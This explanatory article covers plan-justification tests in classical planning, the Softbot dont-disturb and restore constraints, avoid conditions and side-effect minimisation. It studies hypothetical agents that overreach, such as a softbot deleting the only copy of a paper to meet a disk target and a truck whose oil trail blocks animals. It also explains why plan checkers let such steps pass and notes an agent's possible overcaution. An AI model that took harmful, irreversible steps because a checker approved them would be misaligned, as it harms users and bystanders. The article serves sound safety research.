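# Why plan steps that serve the goal can still overreach or cause harm

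## How a plan checker decides that a step is justified

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a description of the starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to one in which the goal holds. Planning researchers call a step justified if it contributes to the goal, and they have had exact tests of varying strictness for this since the early 1990s.

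The tests matter for the safety of AI systems because a system can be designed to have its plans checked before it acts. A plan generator proposes steps, and a plan checker, which may be a program or a person, rejects any that the goal does not need. If a system tasked with tidying a database also proposes to copy the customer list to another machine, the checker can examine whether tidying requires the copy. Unexplained steps are a sensible place to look for trouble, but a step that serves the goal can still do harm. It can also overreach, which means taking or using more access, resources or scope than the person who set the task authorised. Why a check for justification lets such steps through depends on exactly what the checker computes.

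### Actions, plans and causal links

Much of the field still describes actions in the form used by STRIPS, a problem solver from the Stanford Research Institute (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). STRIPS searches for a sequence of actions, which the paper calls operators, that transforms an initial model of the world into one in which the program can prove the goal true.

In the STRIPS form, a state is a set of facts. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). Taking the action in state *s* is possible only if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and the new state is

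*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

An action changes only the facts on its add and delete lists. A plan is valid if each step's preconditions hold when that step begins and the goal holds after the last step. This representation makes large assumptions: each action has exactly the effects listed, actions happen one at a time, the planner knows the complete starting state, and nothing else changes anything in the meantime.

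Fink's 1992 master's thesis, *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, uses a kitchen with a kettle, a cup and a glass. Each vessel is empty or holds water. The water can be hot or cold in the kettle and the cup, but only cold in the glass. Eight actions change what the vessels hold.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fill kettle | kettle empty | kettle cold |
| Boil kettle | kettle not empty | kettle hot |
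| Fill cup hot | kettle hot, cup empty | cup hot |
| Fill cup cold | kettle cold, cup empty | cup cold |
| Heat cup (in a microwave) | cup not empty | cup hot |
| Empty cup | cup not empty | cup empty |
| Fill glass | kettle cold, glass empty | glass cold |
| Empty glass | glass not empty | glass empty |

A vessel has one content at a time, so an action that makes the kettle hot also ends its being cold.

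Suppose all three vessels are empty and the goal is a cup of hot water. One valid plan is to fill the kettle, boil it, and fill the cup with hot water. A checker can show why this works by listing the plan's causal links. A causal link records that one step produces a fact that a later step or the goal requires. This plan has five causal links if the starting situation counts as a producer.

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
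|---|---|---|
| starting situation | kettle empty | fill kettle |
| fill kettle | kettle not empty | boil kettle |
| boil kettle | kettle hot | fill cup hot |
| starting situation | cup empty | fill cup hot |
| fill cup hot | cup hot | goal |

Programs often treat the goal in the last row as one more step. For example, in *Which Actions Are Always Necessary in Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning?*, Zhang and Darwiche (2024) end the sequence with a dummy action that has the goal as its precondition and no effects.

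*Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) defines a threat to a link as a step that deletes the linked fact and could come between the step that produces the fact and the step that needs it. If somebody poured cold water into the cup right after filling the kettle, the cup would no longer be empty when the hot water was ready, so the last step could not go ahead. A plan is valid when every precondition has a link and no link is under threat.

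The links also serve as explanations. If a user asks why the plan boils the kettle, a program can follow the chain: boiling makes the kettle hot, a hot kettle allows the hot pour, and the pour achieves the goal. In *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, a 2023 conference paper, Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati report that causal links have become the primary way of explaining why a plan requires an action. But a link does not prove that the plan needs the step. They also warn that a redundant action can have a causal link, for example when the fact it supplies was already true.

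### Four tests of increasing strictness

Fink and Yang's 1993 paper *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* begins with a plan for making tea: put a tea bag into a cup, boil water in a kettle, and pour the water into the cup. If the water in the kettle is already hot, the plan works without the boiling step. Fink and Yang wanted programs that find and remove such steps, and they compared several definitions of "useless."

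Backward justification, the weakest kind, relies only on causal links. A step passes if it establishes a fact required by the goal or by another step that passes. To establish a fact, a step must be the last one to make it true before it is required. Because a step's status depends only on what follows it, the program works from the end of the plan to the beginning, deleting every step that fails. This check is quick but rather lax. Suppose the goal is a cup of hot water, and the plan is to pour hot water from a kettle into an empty cup and then put the cup in a microwave. The microwave step passes because no later step makes the water hot, even though the water was already hot before it went in.

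Well-justification instead tests a step by removing it. A step is well-justified if the plan fails without it, either because a later step loses a precondition or because the goal no longer holds at the end. The microwave step fails this test. Every well-justified plan is also backward justified, because if some steps supplied nothing, the last of them could be removed without making the plan fail. Fink and Yang's own example starts with cold water in the kettle. The plan is to boil it on the stove, pour it into the cup, and then microwave the cup. Either the stove step or the microwave step can be removed, but not both, so the plan fails the test and has two well-justified versions. The test doesn't favour either version, so a program that happens to try removing the stove step first will keep the microwave step, regardless of how that affects anything besides the cup.

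Testing steps one at a time has a weakness of its own, which Fink and Yang show with another plan for heating water:

1. Fill the cup.
2. Empty it.
3. Fill it again.
4. Heat it in the microwave.

A plan to heat a cup of water has four steps: fill the cup, empty it, refill it, and microwave it. Each step is justified when checked alone, because removing it makes the plan fail. Without step 1, there is nothing to empty. Without step 2, the cup is still full and can't be refilled. Without step 3, the cup goes into the microwave empty, and without step 4, the water stays cold. But the plan still works without steps 2 and 3, or without steps 1 and 2, because the refill is needed only if the cup has been emptied. A plan is perfectly justified if removing any step or group of steps makes it fail.

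Greedy justification approximates that standard and is practical to compute. The program removes one step, then keeps removing any steps that lose a precondition as a result, until all the remaining steps can run. If those steps still reach the goal, the first step removed was useless. In the cup example, removing the emptying makes the refill impossible, so the program removes the refill too. The remaining steps, filling and heating, still reach the goal.

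The approximation misses some groups of unnecessary steps. For example, a plan (not one of Fink and Yang's) might start with a full cup and a full jug on the counter and have to end with both on the table, still full. Its steps are to empty the cup, empty the jug, refill both at a double tap that works only when both are empty, and carry them to the table. If the program removes the step that empties the cup, the refill becomes impossible and is removed too. The jug then stays empty and the goal fails, so emptying the cup passes the test. Every other step passes by the same reasoning, although the first three could be removed together without affecting the goal.

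To be sure of catching every such group, a checker may have to try a great many groups of steps. A plan of *n* steps has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred steps. Fink and Yang state that finding a perfect justification is NP-hard even when the steps have a fixed order, and Fink's thesis gives the proof. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

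| Test | The plan passes if | Time to find a version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backward justification | each step supplies a fact to the goal or to another step that passes | *E*·*n*² |
| Well-justification | no single step can go | *P*·*n*⁴ |
| Greedy justification | no step can go along with the steps that fall with it | *P*·*n*⁵ |
| Perfect justification | no group of steps can go | NP-hard |

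Here *E* is the total number of effects in the plan and *P* is the total number of preconditions. The times are upper bounds, up to a constant factor, for plans that leave part of the ordering open. When the order is fixed, the greedy method takes only (*P* + *E*)·*n*² time, so it is a reasonable choice for checking long plans.

Fink and Yang recommend using the tests to remove useless steps from the output of planners such as STRIPS, which do not always find the shortest plan. They also recommend them for reusing old plans. Someone who has a plan for two goals and now wants only one of them can remove the steps that served the other. Fink and Yang consider a plan good if it has no useless steps. They do not consider whether a step causes harm, and their purpose gave them no reason to.

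Fink's thesis distinguishes the primary effect of boiling water in a microwave, a cup of hot water, from side effects such as heating the room and using electricity. He draws this distinction to make planning more efficient. A planner that uses each action only for its primary effect will never boil water to warm the room, but it will still boil water for tea, however warm the room gets.

### Later versions of the tests

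Fast modern planners often return plans with superfluous steps, so the plans still need cleaning up. Noor and Siddiqui trace the history of this clean-up. Other researchers reinvented greedy justification in 2010 under the name Action Elimination, and a later variant looks for all the useless groups of steps it can find and removes the one with the highest cost first. Exact methods also exist. One turns the clean-up into a new planning problem in which the planner may keep or skip each step of the old plan.

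Noor and Siddiqui's own program rearranges plans, swaps parts of them for alternatives, and then deletes any steps that have become redundant. In one of their examples, a lift carries a passenger from floor 2 to floor 3, then goes down two floors to fetch a second passenger from floor 1. When a second lift takes over that passenger, the first lift no longer needs to move from floor 3 back to floor 2. The program deletes that move, and the plan shrinks from nine steps to seven. The move was justified only by what the rest of the plan required, so it could become redundant without itself changing.

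*ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning problems for language models, includes questions based on these tests. The model is given a plan and must determine whether a particular action, or a pair of consecutive actions, can be removed with the plan still reaching its goal. The benchmark does not test groups larger than pairs, and a program can check pairs in polynomial time. It also relies on the known result that every action in an optimal plan is justified. If every action has a positive cost and some group of actions could be removed, removing it would lower the plan's total cost, so the original plan would not have been optimal. A planner that always finds an optimal plan will therefore pass even the strictest test every time, regardless of what its plans do to things outside the goal.

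The classical tests assume that the effects of each action are certain. When they are uncertain, a planner returns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an action can't be tested just by deleting it from a policy, because the rest of the policy depends on reaching the state that the action brings about. They instead look at possible runs, and count an action at a given state as required if every sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal fails once the action is removed.

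Sreedharan and colleagues' program checks this with two copies of every fact. One copy tracks the policy's current state, and the other tracks what the actions have supplied to each other. To test an action, the program lets it change only the first copy. If the goal is then out of reach, the action is required. In their running example, a daily planner tells someone who wants to get to the office to order doughnuts first. The order has more than one possible outcome, and the step is required if each outcome supplies at least one fact that a later action may need. When every action in a plan has only one possible outcome, the definition agrees with Fink and Yang's well-justification. The definition is demanding, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that a policy can reach its goal without containing any required actions.

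Zhang and Darwiche separate the actions that a sequence always needs from those it needs only because of how one run happened to go. In their example, a car has to get from A to E by way of B and C, and any leg may cause a flat tyre. The tyre goes flat on the first leg, so the agent picks up a spare at B and changes the tyre before going on. That run needs all five actions, but only the three moves are always necessary, because the two repair actions would have been pointless if the tyre had held. An action is always necessary if it is needed however this sequence turns out, even if another route would avoid it. Within a single run, whether an action is necessary depends on what it could achieve, so if the first attempt to change the tyre fails and the second succeeds, the failed attempt still counts as necessary.

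Agents that run on language models often work without a table of preconditions and effects, so the idea applies to them more loosely. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a paper about memory for such agents, treats redundant actions as a sign of what an agent has failed to retain. It defines an action as redundant if it reveals no new information, causes no change of state relevant to the task, and satisfies no precondition for a later step. Each action is judged by what was known before it, so searching an empty drawer is not redundant if the object might have been there. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text, 16.4 per cent of the actions by the paper's agent were redundant, compared with 34.1 per cent for PABU, a rival system.

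Ding and colleagues sort redundant actions into five kinds. One of them, unnecessary manipulation, covers actions that change something and are irrelevant or destructive to the task, such as moving an object out of the place where the task required it to be. Their agent's rate for this kind was zero, which is a good result for the task but doesn't measure damage to anything else. An action that advanced the task and broke a vase would not be counted. The condition about information is also loose. An action that reveals anything new doesn't count as redundant, even if the agent is reading a private letter while looking for a laptop. A tighter wording in the main text counts information only if it resolves an uncertainty that matters for the task, so reading the letter would probably be redundant under that wording.

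### What a pass leaves open

In Fink's kitchen example, the plan is to fill the kettle, boil it and fill the cup with hot water. The plan passes even the strictest test, perfect justification, because it would fail to reach its goal if any step or group of steps were removed. It would still pass if somebody else in the kitchen wanted a glass of cold water, because the test only checks whether the steps are needed for the plan's own goal.

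Boiling the kettle also leaves no cold water, and a cold kettle is the only way to fill the glass. The table has no action that cools or empties the kettle, so no one can fill the glass after the boil. The model includes this loss, but it doesn't affect the test, because a lost fact matters there only if a later step of the plan or the goal requires it.

A checker tests a plan without one of its steps in a planning model, which is only as good as the person or program that wrote it. Fink mentions the electricity and the warm room in his introduction, but his table of actions includes neither, so no test based on the table could detect them. He also states his assumption that the kettle is too large to run dry. With a small kettle, a plan to fill the cup and then the glass would pass every test but might leave the glass empty. Likewise, a checker of this kind can reject a step for lack of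 authorisation only if someone has written the authorisation into the model as a precondition.

The removal tests compare a plan only with shorter versions of itself, so they don't show whether a different plan could do without the step. This kitchen allows another plan of the same length: filling the kettle, filling the cup with cold water, and heating the cup in the microwave. That plan is also perfectly justified and reaches the same goal, and it leaves cold water in the kettle for the glass. Filling the kettle is a landmark action because it occurs in every plan for hot water here, but boiling the kettle is not. A checker that finds the boil necessary has shown only that the original plan needs it, and that plan needs it because whoever wrote it chose to fill the cup from a hot kettle. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes how a planner can make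 such a choice on request, by starting from an action that a user has picked and building a plan in which a later step depends on it.

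## The software agent that deletes the only copy of a file to free disk space

The Internet Softbot, short for software robot, was a program of the early 1990s that worked out which Unix and internet commands would achieve a user's goal. If a user told it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it would look up everyone there called Mitchell, ask the user to choose if there were several, and send the files. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Etzioni and Weld, who worked on the program at the University of Washington, say its greatest danger comes from its ability to plan. A planner is sound if every plan it returns reaches the goal. They argue that soundness isn't enough, because many plans may reach the same goal with different side effects.

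*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical softbot, or software agent, instructed to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The softbot could succeed by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers, without first backing them up to tape. Weld and Etzioni work out how a planner might prevent this. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which in his stories outranks the duty to obey orders.

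### A deletion that passes every test

Suppose the disk holds 100 megabytes and 93 are in use. The only file the agent can remove is paper.tex, which takes up 4 megabytes and exists nowhere else. Nothing on the disk can be compressed further. The plan has one step, deleting paper.tex, and two causal links.

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| starting situation | paper.tex on disk | delete paper.tex |
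| delete paper.tex | disk use below 90 per cent | goal |

The deletion achieves the condition the goal requires, and no later step achieves it again, so it passes backward justification. The other three tests, well-justification, greedy justification and perfect justification, check whether the plan still reaches its goal when steps are removed. The plan passes all three because the deletion is its only step, and without it disk use stays at 93 per cent and the goal fails.

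In Fink's kitchen, a checker could have found a less damaging plan by considering alternatives. That would not help here because deleting paper.tex is a landmark action, meaning that every plan that reaches the target includes it.

Losing the paper did not change any of these results, and a short proof shows that such a loss never does. Take a valid plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and give one of its steps, *a*ₖ, an extra effect that changes some fact *q* that neither the goal nor any later step requires. Then run any selection of the plan's steps, in order, once with the extra effect and once without it.

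1. Up to *a*ₖ the two runs are identical.
2. After *a*ₖ the states can differ only in *q*. Each later step changes the same facts in both runs, and whether it can go ahead depends on its preconditions, which do not include *q*.
3. So the same steps can run in both cases, and either both runs reach the goal or neither does.

The three removal tests depend only on these outcomes, so their verdicts stay the same. Backward justification depends only on facts that the goal or a later step requires, and *q* is not one of them, so its verdict doesn't change either.

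The fact *q* could be that the only copy of a paper exists, or it could be the colour of a light on the disk drive. The plan would pass the tests either way, so a pass doesn't show which it is. The tests protect a fact only while a later step in the plan needs it. If the task had been to print paper.tex and then free some space, a plan that deleted the file before printing it would be invalid, because the deletion would remove a precondition of the printing step. A plan that printed the file and then deleted it would pass.

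Checking for justification prevents some damage, because removing a useless step also removes its side effects. But it can also remove precautions. Suppose a planner copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes the original from disk. The copying step supplies nothing that the deletion or the disk-space target requires, so it fails even backward justification. A program that removes unjustified steps, as Fink and Yang recommend, would remove the copying step and keep the deletion.

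### Constraints that outrank the goal

Weld and Etzioni wanted a description of harm that a planner could check quickly, so they chose a narrow language in which the user writes constraints. They decided against a utility function, which scores states of the world by how good they are, because the agent would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. They also considered making the agent prove, in a more general logic of time, that each action is harmless, but judged that this would take too much computation.

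A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that the agent must not make false. To protect files, a user could write

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*x*) ∨ isa(*x*, file)).

The sign ∨ means "or", and the constraint applies to every *x*. If *x* is a file on the disk or has a copy on tape when the agent starts, at least one of the two must still be true after every step. When a file is both on the disk and on tape, the agent may delete either copy but not both.

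Formally, let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after step *j*. Let *C* be the condition and *C*θ the condition with particular objects in place of its variables. A sequence of *n* steps satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every such replacement θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ,

where ⊨ means that the condition on the right follows from the description on the left. The formula asks the agent only to avoid creating new violations. If a constraint is about keeping a user's files private and one of them is already public, the agent need not do anything about that file. One advantage is that constraints can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. With ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true over some period, no program can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent.

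The planner enforces the constraints while it builds the plan. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, using a function that Weld and Etzioni call *violation*. The function returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For an effect that makes *P* false and a constraint that protects *P* ∨ *Q*, it returns "*Q* is false", because the constraint still holds if *Q* is true. It returns "false" if no conflict is possible and "true" if the effect is bound to break the constraint.

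Deleting paper.tex means it is no longer a file, so the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". Whenever the function returns anything other than "false", the planner must choose one of four responses.

| Response | When the planner can use it | For the deletion of paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file |
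| Evade | The planner can ensure that the circumstances returned by *violation* do not hold after the action | Copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Always | Leave out the deletion and look for another way to free space |

Confronting would be possible with a command that moves a file and overwrites any file with the same name at the destination, since the planner could add the move on condition that the name is free. To evade, the planner works backwards from the requirement that paper.tex be on tape after the deletion. Deleting the file from the disk doesn't put it on tape, so the copy must exist beforehand, and the planner adds the copying as a subgoal. Every plan for this disk contains the deletion, so on a machine without a tape drive the planner finds no acceptable plan, and Weld and Etzioni say that the agent should then refuse the request.

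A separate plan checker would also need the constraint. Given only the disk target, it would still reject the tape copy as unnecessary.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions matter only at the end. An agent that searches old mail may have to decompress the files to read them, and the user will not mind as long as it compresses them again. For such cases Weld and Etzioni define a weaker constraint, restore. A plan for goal *G* satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ,

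if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

Only the final state *W*ₙ counts, and the agent is exempt under the last part when the goal contradicts the condition, for example when the user has asked for a decompressed file. A direct order therefore takes priority over tidiness, just as a dont-disturb constraint takes priority over a direct order.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then uses the *violation* function to find what the plan has disturbed, sets cleanup goals, and tries to extend the plan to achieve them. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and goes on to the next. This is more lenient than the formula, which allows a mess only if the goal requires it.

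Because of the ranking, the agent would lose paper.tex if there were no tape drive and the user had protected the files with restore instead of dont-disturb. In the first phase, the agent would plan the deletion. In the second, it would look for a way to have the paper on disk or tape at the end while keeping the disk below 90 per cent. Finding none, it would give up that cleanup goal and carry out the deletion.

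Weld and Etzioni also describe a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A restore constraint would require the robot to clear the road. A justification check that accepted only steps that help fill the pothole would reject the cleanup, as it rejects the tape copy.

The two-phase method can miss a tidy plan. The first phase may pick an action whose mess nothing can clean up, even when another action would have reached the goal without any mess, and the second phase does not revisit that choice. Revisiting it could mean searching through all the ways of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they looked at, which they say is partly because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. Deleting the only copy of a file is not, so there is good reason to protect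 such files with the stronger constraint.

Checking one action against one dont-disturb constraint takes time proportional to *e*·*c*, where *e* is the number of basic facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint after conversion to a standard logical form. This is much faster than checking for perfect justification. The number of plans the planner will have to consider is harder to predict. Rejecting an action removes a branch from the search, which can save time, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan and may never stop.

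### Harms that nobody wrote down

The constraint works for paper.tex because somebody foresaw the danger and described it correctly, but a small error in such a description can still let the paper be lost. Suppose the agent also has a command, as Unix systems do, that empties a file without removing it. An empty paper.tex is still a file, so *violation* returns "false" and the planner adds the command without copying anything to tape. The disk drops to 89 per cent and the paper's contents are lost. A constraint that also protected the contents of files would close this gap, but the agent would then have to refuse a user's request to correct a spelling mistake, or copy the file to tape before each correction.

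Like STRIPS, the method also assumes that the starting state is fully known and that only the agent changes the world. If the planning model records a tape copy of paper.tex but the tape is blank, the planner treats the file as safe to delete. A file that a colleague saves after the agent has started is also unprotected, because the planner would disavow a threat to a file that did not exist at the start. Neither the *violation* test nor the justification tests can detect an effect that is missing from the planning model.

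The real softbot had incomplete information, since it could not assume that it knew the contents of every database on the internet. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, describe a planner that alternates between planning and acting because it often has to look something up before it can decide what to do. In their earlier article on the softbot, they had called the safety ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented", and in 1995 they still listed safety systems among the most pressing problems for research.

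Weld and Etzioni say their work raises more questions than it answers. They ask whether constraints of this kind are the right way to represent harm, whether an agent could weigh harms against benefits without a computationally heavy utility calculation, and, most important in their view, how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also consider an agent that protects people from their own mistakes. A constraint could be written to cover particular people, so that the agent would stop Sam from deleting his files or clean up after him. They expect users would find this extremely annoying. In a complex world, the agent might also turn down useful work and spend all its time watching for dangers.

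Another open problem is how to keep an agent from consuming more than necessary when its goal legitimately requires using up a resource. Weld and Etzioni suggest a min-consume constraint, under which the agent would have to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. Perfect justification does not guarantee this. Suppose the agent can delete one file of 4 megabytes or any of four files of 1 megabyte each, and the user wants to lose as few files as possible. Deleting the four small files is perfectly justified, because deleting only three would leave the disk exactly 90 per cent full, and the target is below 90 per cent. Deleting the large file is also perfectly justified, and it loses only one file.

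The justification tests never compare these two plans, because neither is a cut-down version of the other. The dont-disturb test would not help either, since it checks only one action at a time. To enforce thrift, the agent has to compare its plan with the alternatives, and Weld and Etzioni concede that it may have to examine every plan for the goal to find the thriftiest. The same amount of computation had discouraged them from using utility functions.

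### Avoid conditions

Planning researchers have since developed faster ways to find plans that avoid conditions a person has ruled out. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study plans that must keep a given formula false in every state, including the first. For the disk, that formula could be "paper.tex is neither on the disk nor on tape".

Unlike a dont-disturb constraint, an avoid condition also counts violations that existed at the start. If the condition is "some private file is public" and one such file is already public, no plan complies, even for an unrelated goal. A user can solve this by naming only the files that are still private. When the starting state is known, a user can rewrite a dont-disturb constraint as an avoid condition in this way.

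The most direct way to enforce the condition is to add its opposite to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. This also fixes the justification check for the disk example. The goal now requires the paper to be on disk or on tape, so deleting it without a copy is no longer a valid plan. If the plan copies the file and then deletes it, the copy step passes the check because the plan fails without it. However, the method was slow in the experiments because adding the condition to every action created a large overhead before the search began.

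It works better to leave the actions unchanged and have the search discard any state in which the avoid condition is true. The planner can save more time by detecting early that it is heading for such a state. For example, an agent that has used its last blank tape for something else has not yet made the condition true, but it can no longer free the disk space without doing so. Steinmetz and colleagues' planner looks for *traps*, sets of states from which the goal can't be reached without making the condition true. It starts with traps described by pairs of facts and learns more from the dead ends it finds during the search.

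They tested the methods on ten planning domains. In six, the original problems had constraints inside their action descriptions, such as restrictions on which passengers a lift may carry together, and the researchers separated these out as avoid conditions. In the other four, which involve road maps, they forbade combinations of roads until no plan was left, then dropped the last prohibition to make the problem solvable again. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

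| Method | Found any plan (573 tasks) | Found a cheapest plan (573 tasks) | Proved that no plan exists (290 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition added to preconditions and goal | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Forbidden states discarded during the search | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| The same, with traps | 279 | 198 | 139 |

Traps helped only a little when a plan existed. In three of the domains they could not detect any additional states, because every state doomed by the avoid condition already satisfied it. They helped much more when no plan existed, although the researchers had built those tasks so that the avoid condition would strongly affect them. A proof that no plan exists is useful to an agent like Weld and Etzioni's. If every way of freeing disk space would lose the paper, the proof gives the agent grounds to refuse, whereas a planner that cannot prove this might keep searching indefinitely.

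The user still has to name the harm. Steinmetz and colleagues designed most of their benchmarks assuming that a human would specify the avoid condition. They suggest that a program could instead analyse the domain beforehand and work out which regions of states are unsafe, but somebody would still have to define "unsafe". Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, do without a list of harms. They define negative side effects by how a plan affects the agency of others in the same environment.

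## The robot truck whose oil trail stops animals reaching their goals

Klassen and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small grid called the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to reach a factory. It shares the grid with a beaver, which may want to get to a tree or to some wood, and a raccoon, which may want to wash its hands in a fountain. All three move one cell at a time and can't pass through walls or each other. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. The truck can clean the oil from up to three cells.

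If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals. This plan is perfectly justified, because the truck wouldn't arrive if any of its moves were removed. Another plan cleans some of the cells behind the truck. The beaver can then reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different route, but the wood stays out of reach. A program that deletes unjustified steps would delete the cleaning, just as it would delete the tape copy of paper.tex.

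A user who foresaw the problem could write a dont-disturb constraint forbidding oil on particular cells. Klassen and colleagues wanted a planner to find the cleaner plan without such a constraint.

### Three ways to count side effects

The simplest method counts the facts that change between the start state *I* and the end state *s*, leaving out any in the goal *G*. Nobody has to list any harms. A cell that the truck oils and then cleans doesn't count, because the method compares only the start and the end. But oil in a corner that no animal visits counts as much as oil across the only path to the fountain.

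Klassen and colleagues therefore add two counts that depend on what other agents can do afterwards. They assume that the truck finishes its plan before anyone else acts. They compare this to roommates who share a kitchen and cook separately, where whoever cooks now should leave things so that the next person can cook too.

To count blocked goals, the planner needs a list *H* of pairs, each consisting of a goal *g* and an agent *i* that could have reached *g* by its own actions before the plan. The score is

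Σ *w*(*g*, *i*) · blocked(*g*, *i*), summed over all pairs in *H*,

where blocked(*g*, *i*) is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the goal and 0 if it can. With every weight *w* set to 1, the score is the number of blocked goals. A user could instead set each weight to the probability that this agent will act next with this goal. The plan with the lowest score is then the one least likely to block whoever comes next.

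To count broken plans, the list pairs each goal with a specific plan for reaching it. A plan is broken if following it no longer leads to the goal. The other agent can skip steps it no longer needs, but it isn't allowed to look for a new route. Blocking a goal always breaks its plan, but a plan can break while the goal is still reachable, as happens to the raccoon. The route with cleaning blocks one goal and breaks two plans.

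### Turning a count into a cost

Existing planners can find the plan with the lowest total action cost. Klassen and colleagues use them by rewriting the planning problem so that a plan's cost equals its number of side effects. The rewritten problem adds bookkeeping actions that come after the truck has arrived. The truck does not physically perform them.

If a cell next to the tree instead started clean, its bookkeeping would go as follows.

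1. The truck drives to the factory. Its moves cost nothing.
2. Once the goal holds, the planner can take an action called *end*, after which the truck can do nothing more.
3. The rewritten goal requires the planner to make a note about every fact outside the original goal, including "the cell next to the tree is oily". It can do so with a tick or a cross. A tick is free, but its precondition is that the fact has the same value as at the start. A cross requires that the fact has changed, and it costs 1.
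4. If the truck has left oil on the cell, the tick is unavailable, so the planner has to pay for the cross.

The planner adds one penalty point for each fact a plan changes, so the plan with the lowest penalty changes the fewest facts. Driving adds no points, so the planner will choose a detour of any length to avoid a single point.

For broken plans, each listed plan has one note. The program works backwards from the beaver's goal through the last step of its plan, then the last two, and so on, to find the conditions under which those remaining steps would still succeed. If any of these conditions holds when the truck stops, the planner gets a tick with no penalty. Otherwise, it gets a penalty equal to that plan's weight.

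Blocked goals take more work because the planner isn't told how the beaver would reach the tree. When the truck arrives, an action called *clone* stores a copy of every fact. A *reset* action then switches control to the beaver, and the planner looks for moves that take it to the tree. If the planner finds them, it ticks the goal at no cost. If not, it marks the goal with a cross, which adds to the plan's cost. Another reset returns the grid to how the truck left it, and the planner goes on to the next goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the lowest possible cost equals the lowest possible score in all three versions.

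### Twelve problems in four domains

The experiments used the wildlife grid and three domains adapted from planning competitions, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles, and hoists store crates. Klassen and colleagues chose domains where agents can easily get in each other's way. They used 12 problems, including two that were copies of another storage problem with irrelevant objects added. In the wildlife problem, the list contained three goals, with one plan for each.

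| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Plans broken | Goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Plans broken | not reported | 1 | not reported | 6.5 seconds |
| Goals blocked | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

Rewriting the problem took less than a second each time. Changing four fewer facts did not help the animals. Minimising broken plans helped them as much as minimising blocked goals, and took about a sixth of the planning time. The plan found by minimising broken plans must block exactly one goal, because it breaks only one plan and every route to the factory blocks at least one goal.

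With three cells of cleaning, the truck can't reach the factory without blocking at least one animal's goal, so some of the harm comes with the task. The method ranks only plans that reach the factory, so keeping the truck where it is is never an option. It would select the best of these plans even if that plan blocked all three goals, so someone else has to decide whether the trip is worth making.

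In the other 11 problems, minimising blocked goals left none blocked. Ordinary planning also blocked none in seven of them, so the improvement came from one floor-painting problem and a storage problem that appears three times. Leaving out the two repeats, ordinary plans broke 40 of the 52 listed plans, and minimising broken plans cut this to 11. In the repeated storage problem, every plan breaks at least three of the seven listed plans, but a plan can still leave all four listed goals within reach. The other hoists could then finish their work, though they would have to replan. Klassen and colleagues warn that such numbers depend heavily on the domain.

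Ordinary planning never took more than half a second, while minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. Irrelevant objects slowed the rewriting, which took 0.9 seconds for the storage problem and 48.5 seconds when every object except the hoists had two duplicates.

One of the floor-painting problems, floortile-a, shows that changing less can do more harm. The ordinary plan changed six facts and blocked no goals. The plan that minimised changed facts changed only two, but blocked a goal. An invented example shows how this can happen. No robot can stand on a painted tile or on one that another robot occupies. Suppose a robot in a passage two tiles wide has to paint the tile beside it and another farther away. An ordinary plan paints the near tile, then moves the robot close enough to paint the far one, and ends there. The two painted tiles are no longer clear, and the move changes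 four more facts: the robot has left its starting tile, it is on a new tile, the starting tile is clear and the new one isn't. Returning the robot to its starting tile undoes those four changes, but a second robot then can't get through the passage, because one tile is painted and the first robot is on the other.

### Limits of the goal list

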